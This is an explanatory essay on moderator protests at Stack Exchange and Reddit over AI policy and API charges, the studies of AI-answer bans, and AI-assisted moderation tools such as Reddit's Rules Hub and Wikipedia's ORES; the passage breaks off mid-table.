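The company feared that moderators were suspending people who had not used AI. In June its vice-president for community, who posts as Philippe, published some of the figures behind the decision in *GPT on the platform*. *GPT on the platform* describes a test of an automatic detector from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff ran the detector on 500 answers from before ChatGPT's release, so they could treat every flag as a mistake.

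The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1. When staff treated any score above 0.5 as a sign of AI, it wrongly flagged about one answer in 5.5. With the threshold at 0.9, it wrongly flagged about one in 13. The company wanted fewer than one in 50, which the detector achieved only at 0.9975. At that threshold, a sample of 500 contains too few mistakes to estimate the error rate precisely, and the detector might miss most AI-written text.

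A detector that wrongly flagged even one in 50 human-written answers would be too inaccurate to scan every answer. The company estimated that only about 2.5% of Stack Overflow's answers were AI-written in early 2023, so a large share of the flagged answers would be human-written.

Philippe also doubted the moderators' decisions. About 0.4% of people who posted at least three answers in a week used to be suspended within three weeks. The figure rose to 6.6% once moderators could suspend people for using AI. These frequent answerers had once written about half of the site's answers, and their number had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. Philippe suspected that false accusations were partly to blame.

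He compared the suspensions with an estimate of the number of AI-written answers. Stack Exchange saves a draft when someone pauses while typing, so an answer pasted in whole tends to leave few drafts. Many people write their answers elsewhere and paste them in, so staff could not tell from a lack of drafts whether a particular answer came from AI. But they could look for changes in the overall proportion of answers with few drafts. By this estimate, AI-written answers had fallen from about 700 a week early in the year to between 70 and 100.

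Philippe calculated that if the suspensions were correct and each person had posted exactly three AI-written answers, there should have been at least 330 such answers a week. He concluded that many of the suspensions were probably mistakes, although he conceded that the true number might be small.

His calculation is weaker than it looks. It implies about 110 suspended people a week, and moderators could suspend someone for a single AI-written answer. If each person had posted only one, 110 answers a week would account for all the suspensions, which is not far above Philippe's own estimate. ChatGPT also made it easy to become a frequent answerer, since anyone could paste in ten answers in an afternoon. One would therefore expect a steep rise in suspensions among frequent answerers even if the moderators were mostly right.

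ChatGPT may also have reduced the number of frequent answerers by leaving them fewer questions to answer. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates that ChatGPT's launch cut the number of questions on Stack Overflow by 14% on average. Philippe replied that there were still about 18 new questions a week for every frequent answerer, but those may not have been questions they could answer or found interesting.

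### The moderators' reply

The moderators objected that the company was blaming them for tools they did not mainly rely on. In posts that Wu and colleagues analysed, they said they judged answers mostly by signs they had learned to recognise. Other users described similar methods in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023). Some thought they could identify unedited ChatGPT text very reliably by reading it, and one relied heavily on a suspected user's earlier posts. The detector's error rate does not show how often a person comparing several answers by the same user will be wrong.

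Philippe wrote that the company assumed people could not identify AI text accurately enough, while the moderators assumed that they could. Neither side had the results of a blind test on Stack Exchange posts, so the moderators' confidence does not show that they were right.

According to *Timeline for GPT on the platform*, one user asked why the company had not plotted the detector's average score for all new answers, including deleted ones, each week for a year. This would have been a better way to use the detector, because one that often misjudges single answers can still reveal a change in the total if its error rate stays about the same. Another user guessed that the detector's usage limits had kept the sample to 500.

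Philippe's remaining argument was that, on appeal, staff could nearly always confirm that a moderator had been right to suspend someone for other reasons, but often could not when the reason was AI. A likely cause, which came to light in the negotiations that ended the strike, was internal company guidance that staff should almost never ask a moderator about a decision. Staff were trying to verify suspensions without asking the moderators who had imposed them, while moderators were sending complainants to staff, believing that staff would investigate properly.

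### Nine weeks without moderators

Moderators began to organise on 1 June in a private channel on Discord, which the company did not control. One of them, Mithical, drafted much of the strike letter. Mithical recalls in *special thanks to mithical*, a discussion on the literature site's board, that the organisers reused software from a 2019 open letter to the company.

The letter, published on 5 June, said that the policy would let false information and plagiarism spread unchecked, and that the company had overridden communities that had already decided what to allow. The Decoder counted 122 signatories in an early report, and eventually more than 1,600 people signed. About 125 of them were current moderators, a little under a quarter of the 541 across the network when the strike ended. This figure is only a rough guide to how many moderators stopped work, because they could strike without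 signing, and signing did not oblige anyone to stay away for the whole nine weeks.

Strikers stopped handling reports and reviewing posts, and many ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting. Charcoal, a volunteer group that finds spam across the network, took its detection program SmokeDetector offline. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that Stack Overflow's moderators had the most leverage because their queues would fill up immediately if they stopped, while a smaller site might cope for several days.

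Most of the evidence about the strike's effects is anecdotal. On Stack Exchange's policy board, one user wrote that spam had risen noticeably and that moderators on some sites could not have kept up without SmokeDetector, even working around the clock. Makyen, one of the strikers' negotiators, warned in August that new reports of AI-written posts might wait a long time because of the backlog. On the mathematics site, however, where nearly all the moderators had signed, one commenter saw no evidence of the strike outside the discussion board and wondered whether the site needed volunteer moderators.

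Geiger and Halfaker measured what happened to Wikipedia when ClueBot NG went down, but nobody seems to have published similar figures for SmokeDetector. The strikers clearly caused enough trouble to make the company negotiate. It is less clear whether the company was more worried about spam, bad publicity or permanently losing experienced volunteers.

The company asked for three representatives, and the strikers elected Cody Gray, Makyen and Mithical. They negotiated with Philippe and two other staff members on a private Discord server, which an employee and a volunteer ran together so that neither side controlled it.

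### What the strikers won

The two sides announced their agreement on 2 August 2023 in a post on Meta Stack Exchange called "Moderation strike: Results of negotiations". Moderators could again remove AI-written posts if they found either one strong indicator or several weaker ones. A strong indicator is something that almost certainly comes from a language model and does not occur in human writing. One user's example was an answer that begins "As a large-language model, I". Weaker indicators are common in AI text but also appear in posts by people.

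The agreement did not specify how many weak indicators were enough. Suppose that three of them each occur in 10% of human answers. If they are independent, all three will occur in only one human answer in 1,000. But if all three are features of formal prose, they will often occur together, and moderators could repeatedly accuse the same careful writers. The safety of the rule therefore depends on how well the indicators have been tested in combination.

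Moderators and experienced users could propose new indicators, which they would test with the company's data and research teams. A staff member had to approve each one. Moderators voted to keep the list secret so that people could not use it to evade detection. This also made the rule harder to challenge, because users whose answers were removed could not look up what had counted against them. Moderators did not have to record their reasons every time, but they had to give them if staff asked, and the company changed its guidance so that staff would ask.

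Under the agreement, the company's researchers would also test how well moderators could detect AI text. Neither side had evidence of this in May. Some staff had already tried the test when the strike ended, and moderators were to try it next. The company also promised to warn people who pasted text into the answer box that AI content was forbidden, because Stack Overflow's moderators had found that many of the people they suspended did not know about the ban.

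Other terms dealt with how the company had imposed the policy. Moderators would have at least seven business days to comment on any new binding network-wide policy before it took effect. Staff could no longer privately order moderators to do things that affected other users unless a public policy supported the order. The company could still keep some details secret, such as the exact signs of voting fraud, if publishing them would help people cheat.

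The negotiators also outlined a way for moderators to rule that the company had broken its agreement with them. At least 20% of moderators would have to vote, and at least 90% of those voting would have to find a violation. With 541 moderators, that meant about 97 votes out of 108 at the lowest permitted turnout. If everyone voted, 55 moderators could block the finding. If moderators found a violation, the company would have to reverse its action and apologise publicly. The percentages were provisional, but the plan allowed volunteers to make a formal judgement without the company's consent.

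*Timeline for Moderation strike* (2023) records that on 6 August Philippe, acting for the company, accepted the agreement as binding. Some users wanted the chief executive to endorse it too, partly because he had recently written about adding generative AI to Stack Overflow. The organisers ended the general strike on 7 August, after moderators on Discord voted 50 to 0 to end it. Individuals still decided for themselves whether to return.

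### The quarrel behind the quarrel

Wu and colleagues studied why one policy had caused such a large revolt. They analysed 2,070 messages from 15 discussions on Meta Stack Exchange, and between August 2024 and April 2025 they interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They concluded, as their paper's title indicates, that AI triggered the strike but was not its underlying cause.

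Many participants traced the trouble to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning and for unclear reasons. Several moderators resigned in protest. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that if the AI problem had arisen in 2015, there would probably have been no strike. Others complained about vague announcements and neglected tools. A former employee whose job was to talk to the community had become so unsure what the company allowed staff to say that they stopped talking.

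The company had also paused its data dump, a regular free download of everything people had posted on the network. Volunteers used it to make copies for people without internet access, including prisoners and people in Antarctica. Many contributors objected to losing free access to work they had donated on the understanding that it would stay open, though they did not mind the company making money from AI developers.

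Wu and colleagues explain the strike using a theory by the economist Albert Hirschman. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Loyal members are more likely to stay and complain, but their loyalty fades if nobody listens. A strike is somewhere between exit and voice, since strikers stop working but intend to come back if they win.

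The theory fits what happened fairly well. Moderators had plenty of voice through elections, discussion boards and employees whose job was to listen to them, but they could not make the company act on what they said. Exit was also difficult. One former moderator who had helped set up an alternative site said, "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Some volunteers had founded Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site, after the 2019 dispute, and more left for it during the strike. But it was small and short of volunteers, and it lacked Stack Exchange's enormous archive and readership.

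Moderators planned the strike in private, then recruited ordinary users through the letter and public discussions. *Reshaping platform governmentality*, another study of the strike, describes how moderators also used the platform's own features to resist. This worked quickly, but a small group did most of the planning, and newer users often learned about the older grievances only after the strike began.

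The interviews probably overstate how much the history mattered to the average striker. Thirteen of the 14 interviewees had been on the network for at least five years, and they were recalling the events more than a year later, when they knew how the dispute had ended. The interviews may not include people who signed the letter only because they were tired of bad ChatGPT answers. Still, the strikers' demand for a review period and a ban on secret orders shows that they cared about more than AI.

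### Whether the company kept its word

The company promptly carried out the central term of the agreement. In the first days of August it withdrew the May policy, replaced it with an interim rule based on the agreed indicators, and published the private version. Philippe also apologised to moderators who had read the private text as accusing them of racism, although the agreement did not require it. One moderator said things were more or less back to how they had been, apart from the length of suspensions.

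In July 2024 the company restricted access to the data dumps it had promised to keep free. It stopped uploading them to the Internet Archive and instead offered them to logged-in users who accepted that the files were not for training language models. The dumps still cost nothing, so the company could argue that it had kept its promise, but people now needed its permission for each download. Some contributors had already begun sharing copies among themselves in case the official ones disappeared.

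The company also announced a set of AI features called OverflowAI in July 2023, during the negotiations. In 2024 it agreed to supply content to Google and OpenAI, and in 2025 it introduced AI Assist, a chatbot that draws on Stack Overflow's answers. The strike agreement gave moderators no right to refuse any of this. The company had promised to seek feedback on major changes early enough to influence their design, but it could weigh that feedback against other considerations and proceed anyway.

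Wu and colleagues believe that the agreement gave the community a more binding role. That is true for policies that moderators have to enforce, because the review period and the ban on secret orders are definite rules. On products, the company promised little more than consultation. Wu and colleagues suggest giving a community representative on the company's board a veto over network-wide moderation policies. The veto would cover a rule about AI-written posts, but even it might not cover a product such as an answer generator.

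The strike restored a power moderators had held until May 2023, with better protection against losing it again. They could act on individual AI-written posts without asking permission, but only by using indicators the company had approved. To win even this, they had to leave sites they cared about without proper moderation for nine weeks, which volunteers cannot do every time they object to a policy.

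### Whether the bans helped

Moderators won the right to enforce a ban on AI-written answers, but the ban may still have been a bad idea. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of such bans by comparing Stack Exchange communities that adopted them with those that did not. The largest problem with this comparison is that ChatGPT was changing all of the communities at the same time.

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, dealt with this using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a community with a ban goes from 100 questions a week to 105, while a similar one without a ban goes from 100 to 92. The first gained five and the second lost eight, so the estimated effect of the ban is 13 more questions a week. The method uses the second community to estimate what would have happened in the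 first without a ban, which works only if the two would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Ma and colleagues matched 15 communities that had introduced bans with 85 that had not, using characteristics such as age, number of questions and answer rate. They followed them weekly from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023, and estimated

*Y*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁*Ban*ᵢₜ + *x*ᵢ + θₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here *Y*ᵢₜ is the outcome in community *i* in week *t*, such as the logarithm of the number of questions. *Ban*ᵢₜ is 1 if the community has a ban that week and 0 otherwise, and β₁ is the effect of the ban. The term *x*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences between communities, θₜ for anything that affected all of them in a given week, and εᵢₜ for chance.

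They found that bans increased the number of questions by about 13% over what they would have expected without a ban. The number of answers per question did not change significantly, but the share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, a drop of roughly a fifth from the average of about 16%.

Clear effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, such as those about language, art or everyday life. The number of questions in these communities rose by about 22%, and the share with a timely accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Neither measure changed significantly in science and technology communities.

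Ma and colleagues suggest that people ask more questions when they expect a human to answer, especially on subjects where experience matters or ChatGPT is unreliable. To test whether reliability matters, they had ChatGPT answer 1,612 old questions, and two annotators compared its answers with the ones the askers had accepted. After the bans, questions increased mainly in communities where ChatGPT did badly, while timely accepted answers decreased mainly where it did well, presumably because contributors there had been using it to answer quickly. Questions outside science and technology also became longer and more personal, so they may have taken more work to answer.

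The network-wide result is fragile. Communities introduced their bans at different times, and the standard calculation can give wrong results when it compares communities that banned AI later with those that had already done so. Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis, comparing each community only with those that had not yet introduced a ban. The effects outside science and technology remained, but the effect across all communities combined was not significant. Some bans also came so soon after ChatGPT's launch that there was little time to observe those communities beforehand.

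The bans seem to have reduced AI text. Ma and colleagues ran a detector on about 230,000 answers and labelled those with a score above 90% as AI-written. The proportion of such answers fell sharply in communities with bans and rose slightly in the others. Philippe's test suggests that a detector used this way could wrongly flag many human answers. But the same mistakes should occur in both groups, so the difference between them is more reliable than the label on any one answer.

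Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, reached a more negative conclusion about the same network. For each forum with a ban, they used data from forums without one to estimate what would otherwise have happened. They found that bans led to fewer and worse questions and answers, and fewer resolved questions. In their view, people partly replaced the missing AI answers with human ones that were even worse on average, which discouraged others from asking good questions.

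The disagreement may come partly from the choice of communities. According to Ma and colleagues, Wang and Zheng's data come mostly from Stack Overflow and similar forums, while the Ma sample includes many small communities on other subjects. That could explain why Wang and Zheng did not find an increase in questions, but not why they found a decrease, since Ma and colleagues found no clear effect of bans on science and technology communities. Both studies found that fewer people got a satisfactory answer, at least quickly.

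A third study, *Unraveling the Impact*, compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a subreddit for similar questions. After Stack Overflow banned AI answers, answers on the site became longer and received more upvotes than those on the subreddit, but the site had fewer questions, answers and first-time contributors. The company had worried about losing newcomers for this reason. But the ban came within days of ChatGPT's launch. If ChatGPT drew more people away from Stack Overflow than from the subreddit, it caused some of the decline attributed to the ban.

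A more serious gap, for a community that cares about accuracy, is that accepted answers and upvotes measure satisfaction, not accuracy. An asker can accept a fluent wrong answer within minutes, and it would count as a success in Ma and colleagues' figures. If a ban removed such answers, contribution would look less efficient even though the site had become more reliable. A better test would have specialists grade a random sample of answers from before and after a ban without knowing which period each came from.

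Such a test would also need recent answers, because Ma and colleagues' data end in April 2023, before the strike began, and language models now make far fewer mistakes in many technical subjects.

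## Reddit blackouts and what the company changed afterwards

A week after Stack Exchange's moderators stopped work, Reddit's moderators began their own protest. They could put pressure on the company faster because Reddit then let them make a subreddit private at any time, which hid its posts from everyone they had not approved. When thousands of moderators did this together, large parts of Reddit disappeared from public view, so people called the protest a blackout.

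Reddit has had two large blackouts. The first, in July 2015, brought concessions within hours. The second, in June 2023, involved about four times as many communities, but Reddit kept the policy that had provoked it and replaced some of the protesters.

### The blackout of 2015

On 2 July 2015 Reddit dismissed Victoria Taylor, an employee who was a go-between for moderators and the company. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why is there a petition to fire Reddit CEO Ellen Pao?*, she also helped moderators run "Ask Me Anything", a forum where public figures answer users' questions. That forum's moderators closed it, and others followed until 2,278 subreddits were closed. The moderators wanted better coordination with the company and better moderation tools.

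Matias recounts that management gave in within hours and put resources into what moderators needed. Within two months Reddit had hired its first chief technical officer, partly to improve its moderation software. The chief executive, Ellen Pao, resigned a week after the blackout, but her departure may have had little to do with moderators' complaints, because the company was already under pressure from racist and bullying groups it had recently banned.

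Matias's *Going Dark* (2016) examined why some communities joined the blackout and others did not. It covered 52,735 subreddits that had received at least one comment in the month before the blackout, and about 4% of them took part. Matias posted his ideas for statistical tests in public discussions and revised them with moderators until the moderators agreed the analysis was fair. He also interviewed 13 moderators, some of whom had not taken part.

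According to Matias's 2016 summary for the Social Media Collective, a research group at Microsoft, subreddits were more likely to join the blackout if they had more moderators, or if moderating them took more work or carried more risk. Moderators were also more likely to join if they took part in "metareddits", forums about Reddit itself, and less likely if they spent more time participating in their own communities.

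These are correlations, but they suggest a problem for domain communities. A moderator who spends their time answering chemistry questions may know a lot about chemistry but know very few other moderators. A platform-wide protest could easily leave out the people best able to judge an AI's answers.

Members did not always support the moderators who joined a blackout. Some communities censured or removed moderators for closing a subreddit without asking members first. Others voted to join, or sent their moderators many private messages demanding that they do so.

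### A price for Reddit's data

The 2023 dispute concerned Reddit's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs read and post on the site. It had been free for years, and developers had used it to build phone apps and moderation tools. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would start charging heavy users. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests from 1 July.

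Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave AI as a main reason. He told NPR, in an interview carried in Michigan Public's *Reddit CEO Steve Huffman* (2023), that companies were training language models on Reddit's conversations and giving Reddit very little in return. He also acknowledged that Reddit would make more money if users of outside apps switched to its own, where they would see its advertisements.

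Christian Selig, who developed the popular app Apollo, estimated that the charges would cost him about $20 million a year. That is about $22 for each of Apollo's roughly 900,000 daily users, nearly twice the $12.31 per daily user at which Waltenberger and colleagues put Reddit's own advertising income. Apollo and three other popular apps announced that they would close.

Moderators had a more practical worry, because many used tools outside the official app to remove spam and hateful posts, according to Fortune (2023). Huffman said that "the vast majority" of moderators did not rely on outside apps. Even if he was right, he may have underestimated the damage, because the minority who relied on them could have done a large share of the work.

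Reddit made some concessions before the blackout began, exempting certain non-commercial accessibility apps from the charges and letting programs that made no more than 100 requests a minute keep using the API for free. Despite the exemption, blind members of Reddit's community for blind people could no longer moderate it by 10 July, according to Techdirt's *Reddit Tells Protesting Mods It Will Remove Them If They Don't Stop* (2023).

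### Waiting out the blackout

*Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (Morris, 2023) reported that nearly 7,200 subreddits had closed by mid-morning on 12 June. The total reached almost 9,000, and the site crashed because so many had closed. Most moderators had planned to reopen after 48 hours.

Huffman told staff in a memo that the protest had not significantly affected revenue and that "like all blowups on Reddit, this one will pass as well". The memo leaked, and some moderators responded by vowing to keep their subreddits closed indefinitely. More than 6,000 subreddits were still closed on 14 June, according to Morris (2023). A day later, Huffman said 80% of the 5,000 largest were open again.

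The blackout reduced Reddit's traffic less than one might expect. Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout* cites an estimate of 6.6% for the week, and Similarweb's *Reddit Captures 7% to 16% Less Audience Time During Blackout* (2023) reports a somewhat larger drop in time spent on the site. Many users went to subreddits that were still open. The moderators had also announced in advance when most of them would end the blackout, so Reddit knew roughly how long it had to wait.

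### Replacing the protesters

Reddit then pressured the communities that stayed closed. If at least one moderator of a closed subreddit wanted to reopen it, staff would remove those who no longer wanted to moderate, according to a staff post quoted by The Verge. Staff cited Rule 4 of Reddit's code of conduct for moderators, "Be Active and Engaged", although The Verge pointed out that the rule did not say this. Reddit denied that it was removing people for protesting and said it was enforcing its code.

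Huffman called the moderators a "landed gentry" who did not answer to their users, and said he was considering letting users vote them out. His criticism had some merit, since most subreddits have never elected their moderators. But Techdirt's *Reddit Ramps Up Its Threats To Protesting Mods, As Ad Buyers Leave* reports that users in many of the closed communities had voted to go private. Staff who forced those communities to reopen overruled the members as well as the moderators.

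Some moderators reopened their subreddits but labelled them as adult content, which made it harder for Reddit to sell advertising there. Reddit said incorrect labels broke its rules and suspended moderators who used them, though it later restored some. At the end of June, it told moderators of subreddits that were still private that they would lose their positions by the end of the week, according to messages seen by Peters, a reporter at The Verge.

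Gizmodo reported that in July Reddit took over r/malefashionadvice, which had more than five million subscribers. An employee posted requests for new volunteers there and in several other subreddits. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Users Heckle Search for New Mods*, users mocked the posts, and one nominated the subreddit's ousted founder for his old job.

Finding someone willing to moderate is easier than finding someone who knows the subject. One new moderator of a home automation forum insisted that expertise was unnecessary, although bad advice about wiring can electrocute someone. Some of the moderators Reddit had removed reportedly did not want to pass on what they knew.

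Nobody appears to have measured whether moderation got worse in these subreddits. The home automation case is only an anecdote, and some of the new moderators may have been better than the ones they replaced.

### How many users left

Waltenberger and colleagues identified 9,125 people who had posted in the subreddits of six third-party apps, including Apollo, and collected about 5.4 million of their comments from January to November 2023. The average number of these users active each day fell by 22% from February–May to August–November, and their daily comments fell by 16%. Among those who had publicly threatened to leave, the number active each day fell by 45%.

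Waltenberger and colleagues conclude that 22% left because their apps closed, but that figure is probably too high. In the previous six months, an average of about six people in the sample made their last comment each day. At that rate, more than 1,100 people, or about 12% of the sample, would have stopped commenting between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second, even if nothing had changed. New arrivals would have offset some of that loss. The clearest sign of an effect is that 331 people made their last comment on 30 June, the day before the apps closed.

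The protest seems to have had little effect on Reddit as a whole. In the ten subreddits most popular with these users, an average of 127,200 people commented each day before the protest and 126,725 after it, a difference well within normal variation. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that Reddit gained $16–18 million a year in advertising revenue from people who switched to its official app.

Those ten subreddits are large forums on topics like football, politics and technology news, where losing a few experts would hardly affect the totals. A medical subreddit could lose its two pharmacists without visibly changing the number of comments. The number might even rise, because more bad advice would get through and people would argue about it.

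Few users moved to another platform. Lemmy, an alternative that no single company controls, grew from about 1,400 active users to 69,000 between June and July 2023, then fell to around 32,000. Reddit, by comparison, had 73 million daily users.

### The end of the blackout button

Both blackouts were possible because moderators could make a public subreddit private or restricted on their own. In 2024 Reddit began requiring them to get staff permission first. Anyone can read a restricted subreddit, but only approved people can post. Moderators also need permission to change whether a subreddit counts as adult content, which had been the protesters' second tactic.

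Reddit promised to answer each request within 24 hours, and it automatically approves requests from communities that have fewer than 5,000 members or are less than 30 days old. Moderators can still restrict posts and comments for up to seven days without asking, according to Tech.co. This helps when hostile users suddenly arrive in large numbers, but it is a weak form of protest because everything already posted stays visible.

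The company said openly that it wanted to prevent another blackout. Its vice-president of community wrote that moderators had used the setting "to break the platform". His strongest argument was that a closure also shuts out members, who may have written most of the posts and may not support the protest. The 2023 blackout did harm members in this way. Reddit could have required a members' vote before a large community closed, but it gave the decision to its own staff.

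Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible* notes that many subreddits can no longer go private at the same time without Reddit's involvement. Small communities still can, but they would be easy to ignore.

In September 2025 Reddit announced that nobody would be able to moderate more than five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors. The limit reduces the power of a few people who controlled many large forums, which is a reasonable aim. It may also make protests harder to organise, since Matias found that connections among moderators helped to predict which subreddits joined the 2015 blackout.

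Reddit still lets users take over neglected communities. Around the end of 2025, a blogger at Coyote Communications found an unmoderated subreddit about volunteering that had had no new posts for seven years. She followed the steps to claim it and became its moderator. She knew the subject well, but acknowledged that the forum "belongs to Reddit."

Moderators are now less able to close their communities, but they have gained other controls over what happens inside them, such as the settings in Rules Hub.

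### Why Stack Exchange's strikers did better

The Stack Exchange strike was much smaller than Reddit's 2023 blackout, but it restored moderators' power to remove AI-written posts. The table compares the strike with both blackouts.

| | Reddit, 2015 | Reddit, 2023 | Stack Exchange, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing volunteers | Company conceded before it came to this | Staff removed moderators and advertised for others | Harder, because most sites elect their moderators |
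| Who negotiated | Moderators of the largest subreddits took a leading part | No elected body; Reddit held talks with app developers | Three elected representatives |
| Main demand | Better communication and tools | Lower charges for the API | Withdrawal of one AI policy |
| Essential tools | Moderators could close subreddits | Moderators could close subreddits, but outside tools needed Reddit's API | Volunteers ran the main spam detector |

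How easily each company could replace its moderators probably mattered a good deal. Reddit could hand a subreddit to anyone who volunteered. Stack Exchange could remove a moderator, as it had in 2019, but almost a quarter of its moderators had signed the strike letter. To replace them all, it would have had to abandon elections or hold them among users who were angry about the same policy.

Stack Exchange could make a deal with an elected negotiating team. Reddit's organisers could publish demands, but nobody could promise that 9,000 groups of moderators would reopen their communities if the company met those demands. Negotiators are of little use unless the company wants a deal, however, and Huffman had said that ending free access was "not a negotiable point".

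The outcomes seem to have depended more on how much the company would lose by agreeing than on how specific the demands were. Stack Exchange could withdraw a week-old policy and lose little. Reddit's moderators made vaguer demands in 2015 than in 2023 but got a quick response, and Reddit could promise them better tools without giving up any income. In 2023 they made a clear demand and lost. They were asking Reddit to give up charges that it considered essential to its business, just as AI companies were becoming willing to pay for its data.

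Who controlled the tools affected how each protest worked. Charcoal's volunteers ran SmokeDetector themselves, so when they switched it off, Stack Exchange lost a useful service and could not have prevented this without building a replacement. Reddit's moderators depended on the company for the API and even for the button they used to protest, which Reddit could later remove.

Three protests are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, especially since the companies' circumstances also differed. In 2015 Reddit was in a leadership crisis. By 2023 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, although Huffman denied that this had influenced the charges. *From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (Schmitz and Samory, 2025) describes the two blackouts as signs of a longer struggle as Reddit grew from a loosely organised site into a standardised business. If this is right, the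 moderators might have lost in 2023 even with elected negotiators and their own tools. The three cases do count against the idea that a larger protest is more likely to succeed.

Moderators protesting against Reddit Answers today would have fewer options than in 2023. They could stop new posts for a week, but the AI could presumably still draw on old ones. Staff could refuse a request to make a subreddit private. If the moderators stopped work, Reddit could replace them for being inactive. Publicity might work better, at least when the AI gives a dangerous answer, since the complaint about kratom got a response within days without a blackout.

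## Tools that let moderators check AI and report errors

The complaint about kratom reached Reddit's staff through a public forum and a news site, which is a poor way to correct an AI system. Better tools would let moderators test the system before readers see its output, look up what it has done since, and report errors to someone who can fix them. Reddit already offers some of these tools for AI that does the moderators' own job.

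### From keywords to intent

AutoModerator, or Automod, acts on posts that match words or patterns moderators give it. It is crude but predictable. A moderator who discovers that a filter for "tren" also catches "entrenched" can rewrite the pattern and be fairly sure the mistake won't come back. But somebody has to maintain the patterns, and as Horne points out, the person who wrote them may have left the subreddit years ago.

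In Rules Hub, which Reddit announced in August 2026, a language model enforces rules according to their intent. According to Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules the software enforces and whether it sends a suspect post to their queue, hides it until a moderator has reviewed it, or removes it. Moderators can also test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read logs of what the system did and why. The logs are probably better evidence of what the system did than of why it did it, because a language model's explanation of a decision does not always match what produced it.

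Testing a rule on old posts is useful because the moderators have already made decisions about them. Suppose they test it on 1,000 posts, 50 of which they removed for breaking that rule. The model flags 60 posts, including 40 of those 50. The moderators can read the other 20 and decide whether the model's flag or their earlier decision was right. They will notice the ten removed posts that the model missed only if they compare its flags with their past removals.

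Missed posts could be the larger problem. *LLM-Mod* (2024) tested a language model on 744 posts from nine subreddits and found that it correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable posts but was bad at catching those that broke the rules. Newer models have very likely improved, but a log of removals still does not include posts that the software wrongly left up.

Some moderators were unimpressed with Rules Hub. Scott's *Reddit mods*, an apparently AI-written newsletter, quotes one who called Automod "load bearing" and said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod, but said that the goal was still to move enforcement to Rules Hub.

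One reason may be that many rules depend on information outside the post. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms, and spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members. Before removing something, moderators commonly looked at the person's profile, their earlier posts and nearby discussions. One subreddit banned self-promotion except on Fridays, an exception that a model given only the text of a post cannot apply.

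Several members of the research team worked at Jigsaw, a part of Google that was developing AI moderation tools, but the team reported that many moderators were wary of automation. One exception was a moderator from an area prone to natural disasters, who wanted AI as a fallback for when a hurricane cut off the whole moderation team and thought it would be fine if the AI removed too much until they returned. How many mistakes a community can tolerate therefore depends on circumstances known to its moderators but not to the platform.

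Reddit made Rules Hub available to new subreddits in August, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit promised not to change existing enforcement until it had tested and proved the replacements with moderators. As of early December, Reddit does not appear to have announced the completion of the wider release it planned for late 2026.

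Moderators are well placed to supervise Rules Hub because they know the job, can see what the tool removes, and can restore posts. But they depend on Reddit for the tools to do this. The Next Web reports that Reddit is further restricting its API and moving outside automation onto its own developer platform, so moderators who build an independent checking tool will probably have to run it there. Moderators' controls also cover only the AI that enforces a community's rules. They cannot preview Reddit Answers or inspect a log of what it told their members.

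### How editors shaped ORES

Wikipedia's editors had more influence over how their AI worked. The Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES) estimated the probability that an edit was damaging. It took no action itself, but bots and reviewing tools could use its scores. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, describe 110 models covering 44 languages, including some that rated articles or sorted them by topic.

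It was attractive because it saved time. Halfaker and Geiger estimated that people would need 483 hours a day to review all 290,000 daily edits across Wikipedia's language editions, even at ten edits a minute. A model that filters out the safest 90% of edits reduces that to about 48 hours.

Many of the models learned from examples that editors had labelled. The labelling tool hid who had made each edit, so that labellers could not hold an editor's inexperience against them. Patrollers, the editors who check recent changes, also influenced what editors labelled. They told Wikimedia Foundation staff that they wanted to treat vandalism differently from a beginner's honest mistake, so staff built one model for damage and another for good faith.

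On the Basque Wikipedia, an editor noticed after a year that a model for rating articles gave too much weight to links that place an article in a category. Staff removed that factor. The model then did slightly worse on its formal tests, but editors said its ratings better matched their own sense of quality. Without someone who used the ratings every day, staff would probably have kept the higher-scoring version.

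Volunteers could also choose the threshold, the score above which a tool flags an edit. At a threshold of about 0.3, ORES flagged 12% of edits on English Wikipedia and caught 75% of the damaging ones. Only about one in five flagged edits was damaging. That error rate is acceptable if a person checks each flagged edit, but not if a bot reverts them all. The developer of such a bot could query ORES for a threshold at which at least 90% of flagged edits were damaging, though the bot would then miss more damaging edits.

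This influence depended on the goodwill of staff, who had to approve every new model. Halfaker led the project and built the system that he and Geiger describe, but they admit that the team kept more control than it had first intended.

### What the flags did to newcomers

Patrollers can see whether an editor has an account and a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Most committed editors create a user page early, so its absence suggests a newcomer. Patrollers may look harder at edits by people without accounts or user pages and overlook equally bad edits by others. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) examined whether ORES reduced or worsened this unequal scrutiny in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

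They compared edits scoring just below a threshold with edits scoring just above it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so a jump in reverts at the threshold is very probably due to the flag. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Flag | Who made the edit | Reverted just below threshold | Reverted just above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
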